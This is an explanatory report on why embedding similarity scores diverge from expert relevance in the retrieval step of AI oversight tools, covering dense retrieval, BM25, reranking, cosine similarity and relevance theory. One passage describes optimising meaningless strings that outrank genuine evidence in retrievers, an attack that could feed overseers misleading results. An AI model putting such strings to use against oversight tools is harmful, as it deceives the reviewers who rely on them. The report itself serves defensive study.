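# When embedding similarity and expert relevance diverge in retrieval-augmented oversight tools

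## How retrieval works and where oversight tools use it

Information retrieval is the field of computing concerned with finding the few texts in a large collection that help with a particular question, as web search does. Many systems built on language models now depend on it. Before the model answers, a program fetches passages from a collection and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on a text that readers can look up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) named this method retrieval-augmented generation. The paper starts from two weaknesses of models that store all their knowledge in their parameters: they cannot easily show where a fact came from, and their developers cannot easily replace an outdated one. A searchable collection outside the model eases both problems, and the paper's retrieval-augmented models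 wrote more specific and more factual text than a strong model without retrieval.

Traceable sources and current texts matter to anyone who has to check an AI system, which is probably why so many oversight tools begin with a retrieval step. Many of them choose passages by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar content should get lists that are geometrically close. A lawyer or an auditor choosing passages for the same question would instead judge whether each passage helps with the task. That judgment is expert relevance, and the software uses closeness of embeddings as a proxy for it.

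### Splitting, embedding and searching

A retrieval system first cuts its documents into passages, often called chunks. In their survey of the field, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a long document covers many themes, and a single embedding of the whole lets the dominant theme obscure the details. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that became a model for later ones. It cut the English Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each, which produced about 21 million passages.

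Splitting a document into fixed-length passages can cut a sentence in half. Overlapping the passages fixes this, but each passage still lacks the context of the full document, so some systems attach a title or a summary to every passage. Missing context is a bigger problem for legal texts than for most others. A clause that begins "paragraph 1 does not apply to" means little without paragraph 1, and a page from the middle of a statute may not mention which country passed it.

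Next, before any query arrives, a model called an encoder turns every passage into an embedding (768 numbers long in the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built), and the system stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length, and the index returns the *k* passages with the highest similarity scores, usually cosine similarity or a closely related measure. This method is called dense retrieval. In the work of Karpukhin and colleagues, *k* is typically between 20 and 100, and it is often smaller when a person will read the passages.

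The encoder processes each passage without knowing the question, so one list of numbers has to hold everything relevant to any future question, and some of that information is lost. A plain search for the *k* nearest passages always returns *k* of them, ranked and scored, even if the collection holds nothing useful.

### Matching words and matching meaning

The older method, lexical retrieval, looks for shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a theory of how likely a document is to be relevant. Each query word that occurs in a document adds to the document's score by the amount

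$$\frac{tf}{k_1\left((1-b) + b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right) + tf}\cdot idf$$

where *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *dl* is the document's length, *avdl* is the average length in the collection, and *idf* is a weight that is large for rare words and small for common ones. The constants *k₁* and *b* are settings, with *k₁* usually between 1.2 and 2 and *b* between 0.5 and 0.8. The fraction levels off as a word recurs. With *k₁* at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45 and ten give 0.89, so repeating a word ten times only about doubles its contribution. The constant *b* controls how far the formula discounts long documents, which contain more of every word. A document that shares no word with the query scores zero.

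Dense retrieval became common mainly because it can match a query to a passage that uses different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer mentions "the villain Sauron". A word-matching system has trouble connecting the two, but an encoder can place them close together. On a set of real Google queries, their dense retriever put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. About 1,000 training pairs of question and passage were enough to overtake BM25 on that dataset, which made the method easy to adopt.

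BM25 kept its lead on one of the five datasets, with 68.8% against 63.2%. The people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and so tended to reuse its words. Legal and compliance searches may resemble this case more than the Google queries, since a specialist often knows the statutory phrase and types it. For these percentages, a retrieved passage counted as a success if it contained the answer. That test is reasonable for trivia but weak for law, where the right words can appear in a provision that does not apply.

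Many working systems therefore run both methods. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a test collection by searching 14,469 internal and external rules held by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. For each query they fetched 570 candidates, 142 by BM25 and 428 by embeddings. They did not split the rules into passages, so the encoder cut off any text that was too long. This meant that the order in which they joined a record's fields (summary, tags, full text) could change its embedding. BM25 ignores word order, so it was unaffected.

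### Reranking and handing over

The first search has to be fast, which makes it less precise. A reranker restores some of that precision. It is a slower model that reads the query and a candidate passage together, comparing them word by word, so it can detect a negation or an exact condition that a single embedding blurs. Its output depends on the query and so cannot be computed in advance, and running it over millions of passages would take far too long. Shah and colleagues put the usual number of candidates at 50 to 1,000. They also point out that no reranker can recover a passage that the first search failed to return.

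In the last step, a person or a language model reads the remaining results. In the Brazilian project, a reranker reordered the 570 candidates, the researchers assembled 20 documents per query, partly by hand, and four of the court's auditors graded each document for relevance. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the passages together with the question and writes an answer. The auditors could open the full document when a summary left them in doubt, but a language model in the basic setup works only from the passages it receives.

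### What an oversight tool does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Technology may support them; in the paper's medical example, software flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior radiologist. This report uses "oversight tool" in a slightly wider sense, to mean software that helps people or other models check the statements and actions of an AI system or an organisation. The overseer is the person responsible for the checking, with the power to correct, stop or escalate. The paper adds that this power is of little use unless the overseer understands enough to recognise when to exercise it. Retrieved passages often supply much of that understanding.

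Oversight tools use retrieval in three ways. The most direct is grounding, where the tool ties a claim to a source. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for researchers and policymakers who need to know what a given law provides. It covered 947 documents on AI policy from many jurisdictions, split into 7,893 segments. Because governments borrow each other's wording, a question about one country sometimes retrieved passages from another, and the language model then attributed the foreign provision to the country in the question. Mathur and colleagues report that this happened occasionally but give no rate. Their retriever stored an embedding for every word fragment, whereas most systems store one per passage, so coarse embeddings cannot fully explain the error.

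A tool can also fetch rules or past decisions and check an output or an action against them. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, that moderates posts by precedent. One model condenses a post into a structured summary that keeps the post's most suspicious phrases verbatim, and an encoder embeds the summary. The system then finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and each retrieved case that reaches its threshold counts as one vote for its label, such as "safe" or "high-risk". The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator.

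No language model checks the post against the written policy after the search, so the verdict depends almost entirely on similarity. Expert judgment enters beforehand, through the case labels and through thresholds that Lu and colleagues tune on labelled posts. They use the structured summary because they think similarity between raw posts may be too crude for decisions near a policy boundary.

Checking against written rules can fail in a different way, when the search finds a rule but misses an exception to it. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up regulation. A general rule requires controlled records to be deleted within 24 hours, and a company deletes an audit record after 36. A similarity search finds the general rule but not the exception for audit records, which is in another paragraph, so the company appears to be in breach of a rule that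 does not apply.

When a language model does make the final decision, the retrieved cases can still influence it heavily. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a policy, a borderline refund or claim request, and three similar past cases. Changing only the past cases' recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by about 42 percentage points, across 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, and 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The researchers chose the past cases themselves, so the experiment does not test a search engine. However, the results suggest that past cases influence a decision most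 when they closely resemble the current request, and similarity search is designed to find such cases.

The remaining use is to show evidence to a human overseer, who makes the decision. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. In one version of the task, an AI assistant searched the web and showed workers selected quotations without giving its own opinion. The interface warned that the quotations were genuine but might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, workers with this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without it. The workers were not specialists, and the assistant used a web search engine, not an index of embeddings over a fixed collection. But like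 many overseers, the workers judged from passages a machine had selected and did not see what it had passed over.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant tells a company that employers in Country A may reject job applicants based on an automated score if they notify the applicants. A reviewer who must approve or correct this advice asks an oversight tool whether an employer in Country A may reject job applicants by automated scoring. The tool searches a collection of laws from many countries and returns the five nearest passages.

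The top result, with a similarity score of 0.86, is a passage from an employment act. It lets an employer reject an applicant based on an automated score if the employer has given notice. The act is from Country B, but the country's name appears only on the title page, not in the passage. Country A's own rule is in a data-protection statute, which forbids any decision with serious effects on a person unless a human has reviewed it. That rule doesn't mention employers, applicants or scores. Its similarity score is 0.71, which ranks it ninth, so the reviewer never sees it.

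The passage from Country B is about the right subject, but an expert in Country A's employment law would discard it on learning where it came from. Such a passage is called a distractor because it resembles the query but does not help to answer it, and can mislead a model or a reader. A reranker applied to the first hundred results might move the ninth passage up if it connected "serious effects on a person" with losing a job opportunity. It might equally leave the distractor on top, since that passage matches the question almost phrase for phrase and nothing in its text shows which country it came from.

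Some tools may then write an answer that cites the foreign act as Country A's law, or mark the company's hiring practice as compliant. Others may only show the passage to the reviewer, who finds that it matches what the AI assistant said. The reviewer can't detect the mistake from the similarity score, which is high because the passage is close to the query. A reviewer who knows Country A's law would catch it, but reviewers use a tool like this largely for law they don't know. The problem, then, is to establish what goes wrong when an expert would discard the passage closest to the query, and who would notice.

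## What an embedding score measures

In the invented example, a foreign employment act scored 0.86 and Country A's own rule scored 0.71. A retriever can produce this ranking while working as designed. The score is a short calculation on two embeddings, and the encoder that produces them learns from pairs of texts that its developers treat as related. Neither step includes a check on whether the passage would settle a reviewer's question.

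### Cosine similarity

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query embedding *q* and a passage embedding *d*, it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction, so the score is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

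Embeddings of just two numbers are enough to show how the wrong passage can come first. Suppose a query has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A foreign law in matching words has (0.6, 0.8), and the exception that governs the case, in quite different words, has (1, 0). All three have length 1, so each cosine is simply a dot product:

- foreign law: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- governing exception: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

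The foreign law ranks first. The score is calculated correctly, but the formula has no term for jurisdiction. A law's country can affect its rank only if the encoder happened to reflect it in the embedding, and developers don't normally reserve any of an embedding's hundreds of numbers for a text's country or legal force.

For embeddings of length 1, ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine, because one minus the cosine is exactly half the squared distance, as Bouhsine showed in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026). Some retrievers instead use the plain dot product, which also depends on the embeddings' lengths. Feng and Watanabe (2026) point out in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that, of the two lengths, only the passage's can change the ranking, because the query's length multiplies every score equally.

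### How training sets the scores

To train an encoder, developers collect pairs of a query and a suitable passage, then adjust the encoder until these pairs score higher than mismatched ones. The standard formula for this is a loss called InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For retrieval, it reads

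$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(q,d^+)/\tau\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp\big(s(q,d_i^-)/\tau\big)}$$

*q* is the query and *d⁺* is the positive, the passage paired with it in the training data. The *k* passages *dᵢ⁻* are negatives, which count as wrong answers. In the original formulation they are random samples, so nobody has judged them irrelevant. The function *s* is the similarity score, often the cosine. Dividing by the temperature *τ*, a small number, magnifies the differences between scores. The exponential makes every term greater than zero, so the fraction is the positive's share of the total. The loss is zero when that share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks.

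In the two-number example, the effect of training depends heavily on the labels. At a temperature of 0.05, the value Feng and Watanabe used, if an annotator labeled the governing exception as the positive and the foreign law as the only negative, the positive's share would be about 4% and the loss 3.24, so training would pull the query and the exception together. If the annotator swapped the two labels, the share would be 96% and the loss 0.04, so training would barely change the embeddings.

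A similarity score reflects the notion of relevance used to create the training pairs. These pairs are often web questions and passages that answer them. Feng and Watanabe, for instance, fine-tuned their retrievers on 82,000 samples from MS MARCO, a widely used dataset of this kind. A passage that answers a web question usually resembles it, while a random negative is usually about something else, so an encoder can probably achieve a fairly low loss by matching subjects. Few web questions would train it to distinguish between two passages that fit equally well when only one states the law of the right country.

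The 2018 paper also shows that a perfectly trained score would estimate a ratio, the probability of the passage appearing with this query divided by its probability of appearing at all. A passage with a ratio of 50 would appear 50 times as often with this query as it does in general. Researchers later used InfoNCE to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and concluded that encoders benefit from learning the ratios themselves. In either case, the encoder learns how texts pair up in the training data, and a passage can be a typical partner for a query without being useful to a lawyer.

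### The dispute over cosine similarity

The best-known criticism of the cosine concerns a different problem, which is that its value can be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple linear models of the kind that recommend films to users. These models predict a user's interest from the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. If the first number of every item embedding is multiplied by ten and the first number of every user embedding is divided by ten, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, 0) start with a cosine of 0.71. This rescaling raises it to 0.995, and the opposite rescaling lowers it to 0.10. Under one of the two training objectives they analysed, nothing determines which version training produces, so the cosine is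 arbitrary.

Steck and colleagues expected similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any. Bouhsine's direct reply accepts their result for models trained on dot products, but argues that the ambiguity disappears if embeddings are held to length 1 during training, as they are in many text encoders. Rescaling them to length 1 after training does not remove the ambiguity. Steck and colleagues had already named training on the cosine as a remedy, so the two papers differ mainly over how broadly the warning applies.

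An ordinary text retriever should use the same similarity measure in search as in training. Feng and Watanabe trained the retriever Contriever in a way that preserved the lengths of the passage vectors. Its ranking quality was 33.4 out of 100 when they searched with the dot product, but 27.3 with the cosine, which ignores those lengths.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity formulas on embeddings from 19 encoders. For the ten encoders whose embeddings were spread fairly evenly over the available directions, the best alternative to the cosine improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001. For the nine with a few dominant directions, the gain was 0.055. Most encoders fine-tuned for comparing texts were in the evenly spread group, where the cosine is already a good choice. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) is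 more critical of the cosine and proposes a replacement that agreed better with human similarity ratings across 11 models.

Both comparisons used pairs of sentences labeled for how similar they are or whether one paraphrases or implies the other. Neither tested whether a passage helps answer a question. In the two-number example, the foreign law resembles the query more than the exception does, so a more accurate measure of similarity would still rank the foreign law first.

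### Four misreadings of the score

The training loss only compares passages for the same query, so adding 0.1 to all of a query's scores would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore determines which passages should score higher than others, but not what score a relevant passage should get, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that a passage has a 74% chance of being relevant. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) found that the popular encoder E5 gave strings of random characters an average cosine of 0.742 with scientific claims, compared with 0.838 for the highest-scoring relevant passages. Converting such scores into probabilities requires a separate set of examples judged for relevance.

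A high score also does not mean that a passage supports a claim. In ArguAna, one of the datasets in Gupta's study, the queries are arguments and the relevant passage for each is a counterargument. With the encoder BGE-M3, the best relevant passages in ArguAna had an average cosine of 0.759 with their queries, while the averages for the other six datasets ranged from 0.533 to 0.654. ArguAna's long queries may explain part of the difference. Even so, a tool that retrieves the passage nearest to an AI system's claim and displays it as support could be displaying a rebuttal.

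Support can also depend on a number, such as whether a company subject to a 24-hour deletion rule took 20 hours or 36. Encoders represent quantities poorly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) gave 24 encoders short phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had closer embeddings. On average, the encoders ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best reached 75%. Two popular encoders placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike as text. Learning new weights for the embeddings' components barely helped. The phrases had no sentence around them, so the experiment doesn't show how encoders treat a deadline inside a statute, but it gives no reason to trust similarity scores to distinguish one limit from another.

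An embedding score does not measure a passage's authority. If a repealed act and the act that replaced it contain the same clause, an encoder gives both clauses the same embedding, so they get the same score for any query. The same is true of a binding rule and a blog post that quotes it word for word. Adding a title or date to each passage would make the embeddings differ, but nothing in the training loss makes the version in force score higher. A tool has to get this information from another source, such as a database field that records whether a rule is current.

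Scores from different encoders are not on the same scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86, but their scores differed. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Depending on the encoder, between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs scored at least 0.8, while people had rated 24.5% of the pairs that high.

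Gupta's retrieval results show the same problem. For the scientific claims, the best relevant passages averaged 0.540 with Contriever, well below the score E5 gave to random characters. Developers therefore need to reset a tool's similarity threshold whenever they change the encoder. Xiaohongshu's moderation system, for example, counts a past case's vote only if its similarity reaches a set level. If developers changed the encoder without retuning the system's thresholds, posts would get different verdicts with no change in policy.

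### Meaningless strings with high scores

Gupta's main experiment tested whether a meaningless string could score higher than genuine evidence, and the random characters were only a control. The experiment covered seven datasets, on subjects including science, medicine, finance and everyday technical questions, and five retrievers that store one embedding per passage. For each of 256 queries per dataset, a program searched for a string of visible characters with a high similarity score. The strings could not contain words from the query and had practically no English words. Gupta then added each string to the full collection and compared its score with that of the highest-scoring passage that the dataset's judges had marked relevant.

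On average, the optimised strings outscored the best relevant passage in 32 of the 35 combinations of dataset and retriever. All three exceptions involved ArguAna. In 28 of the 35, the string's median rank in the whole collection was first. The share of queries for which the string outscored the best relevant passage varied widely. On ArguAna, it was 99.2% with E5 and 19.1% with BGE-M3. Random strings almost never outscored the best relevant passage, so the encoders do not simply give gibberish high scores. BM25 rarely ranked the optimised strings first, as expected of a method that counts shared words.

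Retrievers that compare texts in more detail were less affected by the strings. ColBERTv2 stores an embedding for every word fragment and matches these against the fragments of the query. With it, the relevant passages had the higher average score on five of the seven datasets, though the strings still scored higher on about 60% of queries in the other two. A small reranker, given one relevant passage and one string at a time, ranked the passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. This test is much easier than searching a full collection, but it suggests that a reranker would remove most such strings before a person or a language model saw them.

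These results prove that a passage can be a query's nearest neighbour without containing any evidence or meaning, but not how often this happens with ordinary text. The strings are artificial, and real collections of laws and policies contain nothing like them unless someone plants them. The strings also worked mainly on the encoder they were made for. Those made for E5 on the scientific claims beat the best relevant passage under another encoder, BGE-base, for only 8.6% of queries. An overseer would spot such a string immediately, but the foreign employment act is a more dangerous distractor because it reads like a proper answer. Estimating how common passages like the act are requires experts to grade real search results.

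### Relevant passages with low scores

A search can also fail by leaving out a passage it should have returned. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked in *With Argus Eyes* whether these misses are random or whether retrievers have blind spots, meaning subjects whose passages they systematically fail to find. They sampled entities (such as people, places and concepts) from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and represented each by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article. If Wikidata linked two entities, such as a church and Romanesque architecture, a search with one entity's paragraph should find the other's. Each search ranked this target paragraph among 799 paragraphs about entities with no direct link to the query, and counted as a success if the target came in the top 50.

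An entity's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of searches for it that succeed. Contriever averaged about 0.11, less than twice the 0.06 expected from picking 50 of the 800 paragraphs at random. Other retrievers did considerably better, but all eight persistently missed some entities.

"Relevant" here means linked in a database, so the figure of 0.11 does not estimate how often a legal search would fail. No one assessed whether the paragraph about the church would help someone with a question about Romanesque architecture, and many unlinked paragraphs about other old buildings might reasonably rank above it. The stronger finding is that the misses follow a pattern. Taghavi and colleagues trained simple models to predict an entity's score from its embedding alone, and the predictions correlated with the measured scores at between 0.64 and 0.78, which could not happen if the misses were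 random.

In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used 27 embedding models and 11 retrieval datasets to count how often each document appeared in the top 100 results across all of a dataset's queries. Some documents appeared far more often than others, and the arrangement of a document's nearest neighbours helped to predict which. Some of this variation is expected, since a document on a subject nobody asks about should rarely appear. The number of dimensions (how many numbers each embedding holds) also limits what a search can return, whatever the documents are about.

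Predictable misses are better than random ones in an oversight tool, because its developers can look for them before anyone relies on it. Taghavi and colleagues predicted which entities in a document were hard to find, then indexed extra versions of the document with background text about those entities. This raised a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality by 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten, averaged over eight retrievers and three benchmarks. Adding text only for the entities predicted to be hard to find worked better than adding it for all of them. The method needs a reference source that describes the entity. Wikipedia describes a famous church, but it may not describe a minor regulator or a company's internal policy.

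## What experts mean by relevance, and how far they agree

Taghavi and colleagues counted a paragraph as relevant if a database linked its subject to the query's. Lawyers and auditors apply stricter tests, and information scientists have argued since the late 1950s about how to state them. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, reviewed about 160 papers and found that the term often referred to different relations. The item judged may be a document, a shortened version such as an abstract, or the information a reader takes from it. It may be judged against a person's problem, the need as the person perceives it, a request in ordinary language, or the query typed into a system. The relation may concern the topic alone, or also the task and the context, including what the person already knows.

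A similarity score mostly measures how closely an embedded passage, a stand-in for the information itself, matches the topic of a query. An overseer wants information that helps with a problem, given the task and context.

### From logical to situational relevance

One of the most exact definitions is the "logical relevance" that W. S. Cooper proposed in 1971. As Mizzaro states it, a sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if *s* belongs to a set of premises *M* that entails *r*, and *M* no longer entails *r* without *s*:

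$$\text{relevant}(s,r)\iff \exists M:\ s\in M,\ \ M\models r,\ \ M\setminus\{s\}\not\models r$$

A sentence that helps to disprove *r* is also relevant. The definition excludes sentences that the proof doesn't need, since anyone could add these to a valid argument. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

In the invented example, three premises together entail that an employer in Country A may not reject applicants by automated score alone:

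- Country A forbids decisions with serious effects unless a human has reviewed them.
- Rejecting a job applicant is a decision with serious effects.
- No human reviews a rejection that rests on a score alone.

The conclusion depends on all the premises, so Country A's statute is relevant even though it never mentions applicants. A lawyer supplies the second premise, which connects the statute to the question, from general knowledge. A dense retriever compares the query with one passage at a time and has no step for adding a missing premise. Country B's act is not part of this argument, however closely its wording matches the query.

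Overseers rarely have enough evidence for a strict proof. In 1973 the philosopher and librarian Patrick Wilson revised Cooper's definition to include probability and inductive reasoning, and made relevance depend on a person's goals, situation and the information they already have. He called this situational relevance. Cooper argued that retrieval systems should be evaluated by their "utility", which depends on accuracy, credibility and recency as well as topic.

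*Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) recounts that Wilson also contrasted two kinds of helper. A consultant has read the literature, understands the inquirer's purpose and may advise that no text will serve it. An aid knows how to use catalogues and can produce titles under a heading, but has no opinion about them. A dense retriever is closer to the aid, because it always returns *k* passages. Wilson also believed that an information service should aim to meet people's needs, and that people can feel satisfied when their needs haven't been met. For example, the reviewer who found that the foreign act matched the AI assistant's advice probably felt satisfied, even though the act didn't meet the reviewer's need.

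Saracevic (2007) divides relevance into five types. System relevance is the match an algorithm computes between a query and stored texts. Topical relevance means that the query and the text share a subject. Cognitive relevance depends on what the reader already knows, so novelty and informativeness count towards it. Situational relevance is usefulness for a task or decision. Affective relevance concerns the reader's goals, motives and emotions.

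Researchers disagree about whether topical relevance underlies the other kinds. Saracevic attributes to Dagobert Soergel the view that a useful text is always on topic and meets further conditions. If so, a tool could fetch everything on the topic and leave a reranker or a person to remove what doesn't help. The opposing view is that people can find a text useful even if it is about something else. Saracevic cites work by Swanson and Smalheiser, who connected medical findings from literatures that had seemed unrelated. Clinical tests later confirmed the connections. He adds that people with more expertise are better able to draw such connections. If the opposing view is right, a topical search can lose essential passages before anyone can judge them.

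### Four kinds of relevance for an overseer

An overseer's task is narrower than general information seeking, so it can require more specific kinds of relevance. *Topical relevance* means a passage is about the same subject as the query. *Evidential relevance* means a passage supports or refutes the claim under review, so that a careful reader who trusts it should become more or less confident in the claim.

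A rule has *applicable relevance* if it governs the case. It must be in force at the time and place in question and cover the person and the conduct. An exception has applicable relevance if it removes the case from a rule that would otherwise govern it.

An earlier case has *analogical relevance* when its reasoning also applies to the present one. Suppose a shop refused a refund for a kettle because the customer asked after the deadline. That reasoning does not apply to a new request about the same kettle, written in nearly the same words but made within the deadline. It may apply to a late request to cancel a hotel booking, even though that request has little wording in common with the first.

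### Five hard cases

A reviewer is again checking the claim that employers in Country A may reject applicants by automated score if they notify them. A search might return any of these five passages:

| Passage | Topical | Evidential | Applicable | Analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own draft, repeating the claim | Yes | No | No | No |
| A repealed rule of Country A that allowed the practice | Yes | No | Only to conduct before the repeal | No |
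| A court decision in Country A against an employer that gave notice | Yes | Yes, against the claim | No | Yes |
| An exception in Country A's statute, in different words | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Country B's rule allowing the practice | Yes | No | No | No |

The draft would probably get the highest similarity score of the five because it repeats the claim almost word for word. But it adds no evidence, since the reviewer would be using a copy of the claim to confirm it. This can happen whenever a tool indexes its users' working files alongside its sources. The draft would be evidence only if the question were about what the reviewer had written.

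Applicable relevance can depend on a date outside the passage, as with the repealed rule. An employer that rejected someone before the repeal may have acted lawfully, so a tool that deleted all old law would remove rules that a reviewer needs to check past conduct.

The court decision is one of the most useful results because it refutes the claim. An annotator told to find passages that "support the claim" might still mark it irrelevant. The decision could also be applicable because, in legal systems that follow precedent, it would bind later courts.

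Suppose the employer is a hospital and a distant paragraph reads "Section 9 does not apply to a body listed in Schedule 2". If Section 9 contains the rule on human review and Schedule 2 lists the hospital, this exception changes the answer. The exception does not mention hiring or scoring, and it is relevant in Cooper's sense only together with the section and the schedule. It is also a counterexample to the view that useful texts are always on topic, unless "topic" includes anything that affects the answer.

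Country B's rule is the distractor from the invented example. A judgment by one of Country B's courts might have analogical relevance if Country A had copied the rule's wording and Country A's judges consulted foreign decisions. The rule itself contains no reasoning that those judges could apply.

A single relevance grade hides these differences. An annotator who grades by topic could give Country B's rule a 2, and a lawyer who grades by applicability would give it a 0, without either making a mistake. Saracevic (1996) argued in *Relevance reconsidered* that more than one kind of relevance counts. Developers of an oversight tool therefore have to specify which kind they asked the graders to judge.

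### A test that separates usefulness from similarity

In most test collections, the useful texts also resemble the query, so a retriever can do well by picking texts that resemble it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates usefulness from resemblance. In it, a chatbot should adapt its answers to a user's past conversations. A user might ask for a workout routine, and the right answer depends on the user's age, which can be learned only from an earlier conversation on another subject.

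The benchmark has 1,936 such queries. For each one, Okite and colleagues took a group of conversations that all revealed the necessary fact and kept those least similar to the query. They then added the most similar conversations from a pool of about 700 that revealed nothing about the user. A subset of 895 hard queries depends on the user's age, location or religion.

They also measured how much similarity helps in each benchmark, as the share of queries for which the relevant conversations are closer to the query, on average, than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A share of 50% would mean that similarity doesn't help. The share was between 91% and 99% in three earlier benchmarks, 61% in a fourth, 51% in LUCid, and 22% in LUCid's hard subset.

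Six dense retrievers then searched histories of 200 conversations. They placed a relevant conversation in the top ten for 31% to 38% of all queries, but for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the hard ones. Each hard query has one relevant conversation, so ten random picks out of 200 would find it 5% of the time. Five of the six retrievers did worse than that. Contriever came last, but recent and much larger models also fell below 5%.

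Rerankers had an easier task: they ordered 30 conversations that always included the relevant one. Random ordering would put it in the top ten a third of the time. On the hard queries, rerankers without special instructions put it there between 8% and 32% of the time. Okite and colleagues then told two language models that an important conversation might be unrelated in topic, and asked them to consider whether it would change the answer. This raised Qwen-3.5-27B from 13% to 35%, about the level of chance, and GPT-5.4-mini from 8% to 12%.

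Even when they received only the relevant conversation, four small language models gave a suitable answer 70% to 80% of the time, compared with about 95% when the prompt stated the fact about the user. Stronger models might infer more. On the location queries, which come closest to the problem of jurisdiction, answers given without any history suited the user's country only 8% to 11% of the time, and the models mostly assumed a Western country.

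LUCid shows whether retrievers favor similarity or usefulness when the two conflict. It does not show how often ordinary searches fail, because its designers chose relevant texts that were dissimilar to the query and distractors that were similar. It also used no expert grades, and a user's age is a different kind of information from a statutory exception. The same conflict arises, though probably in a milder form, when an exception appears in a distant paragraph or a foreign law uses matching words.

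### Whether experts agree enough to set a standard

Experts do disagree about which passages are relevant, so a critic could say that there is no expert standard for similarity scores to diverge from. Mizzaro reports that Lesk and Salton, in 1968, found 30% agreement between people who had made a request and others who judged the same documents. A few years earlier, Barhydt had compared subject experts with specialists in retrieval systems and found an average agreement of 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random judging would give. To calculate agreement, he took the share of documents relevant to one judge that the other also accepted, added the share of irrelevant documents that the other also rejected, and subtracted 1.

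Such figures can make agreement look worse than it is. Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 100 documents as relevant, and 5 of those documents are the same. Agreement is often measured as overlap, the number of documents both experts accept divided by the number at least one accepts. Here the overlap is 5 out of 15, or 33%, although the experts gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 documents. Barhydt's measure would give 0.44.

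In the same example, the experts disagree about 10 of the 15 documents. Whatever a retriever decides about one of those 10, it will match one expert and contradict the other, so no retriever can average more than 67% agreement with the two experts. If a retriever returned exactly the documents that one expert chose, the other would call half of them irrelevant. Part of any gap between a retriever and an expert may therefore come from disagreement between experts, and a fair comparison needs grades from at least two of them.

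Arbitrary judgments would score near 0 on Barhydt's measure, well below the 0.35 he found. Much of the disagreement has identifiable causes. In the studies that Mizzaro reviewed, judges became stricter as they knew more about the subject or received more information. This suggests that experts and other judges disagree partly because experts reject passages that merely look right, as oversight tools need to do. Unclear requests also lower agreement, because judges interpret them differently. O'Connor found in 1969 that discussion could resolve disagreements, though Mizzaro points to other work that questions this.

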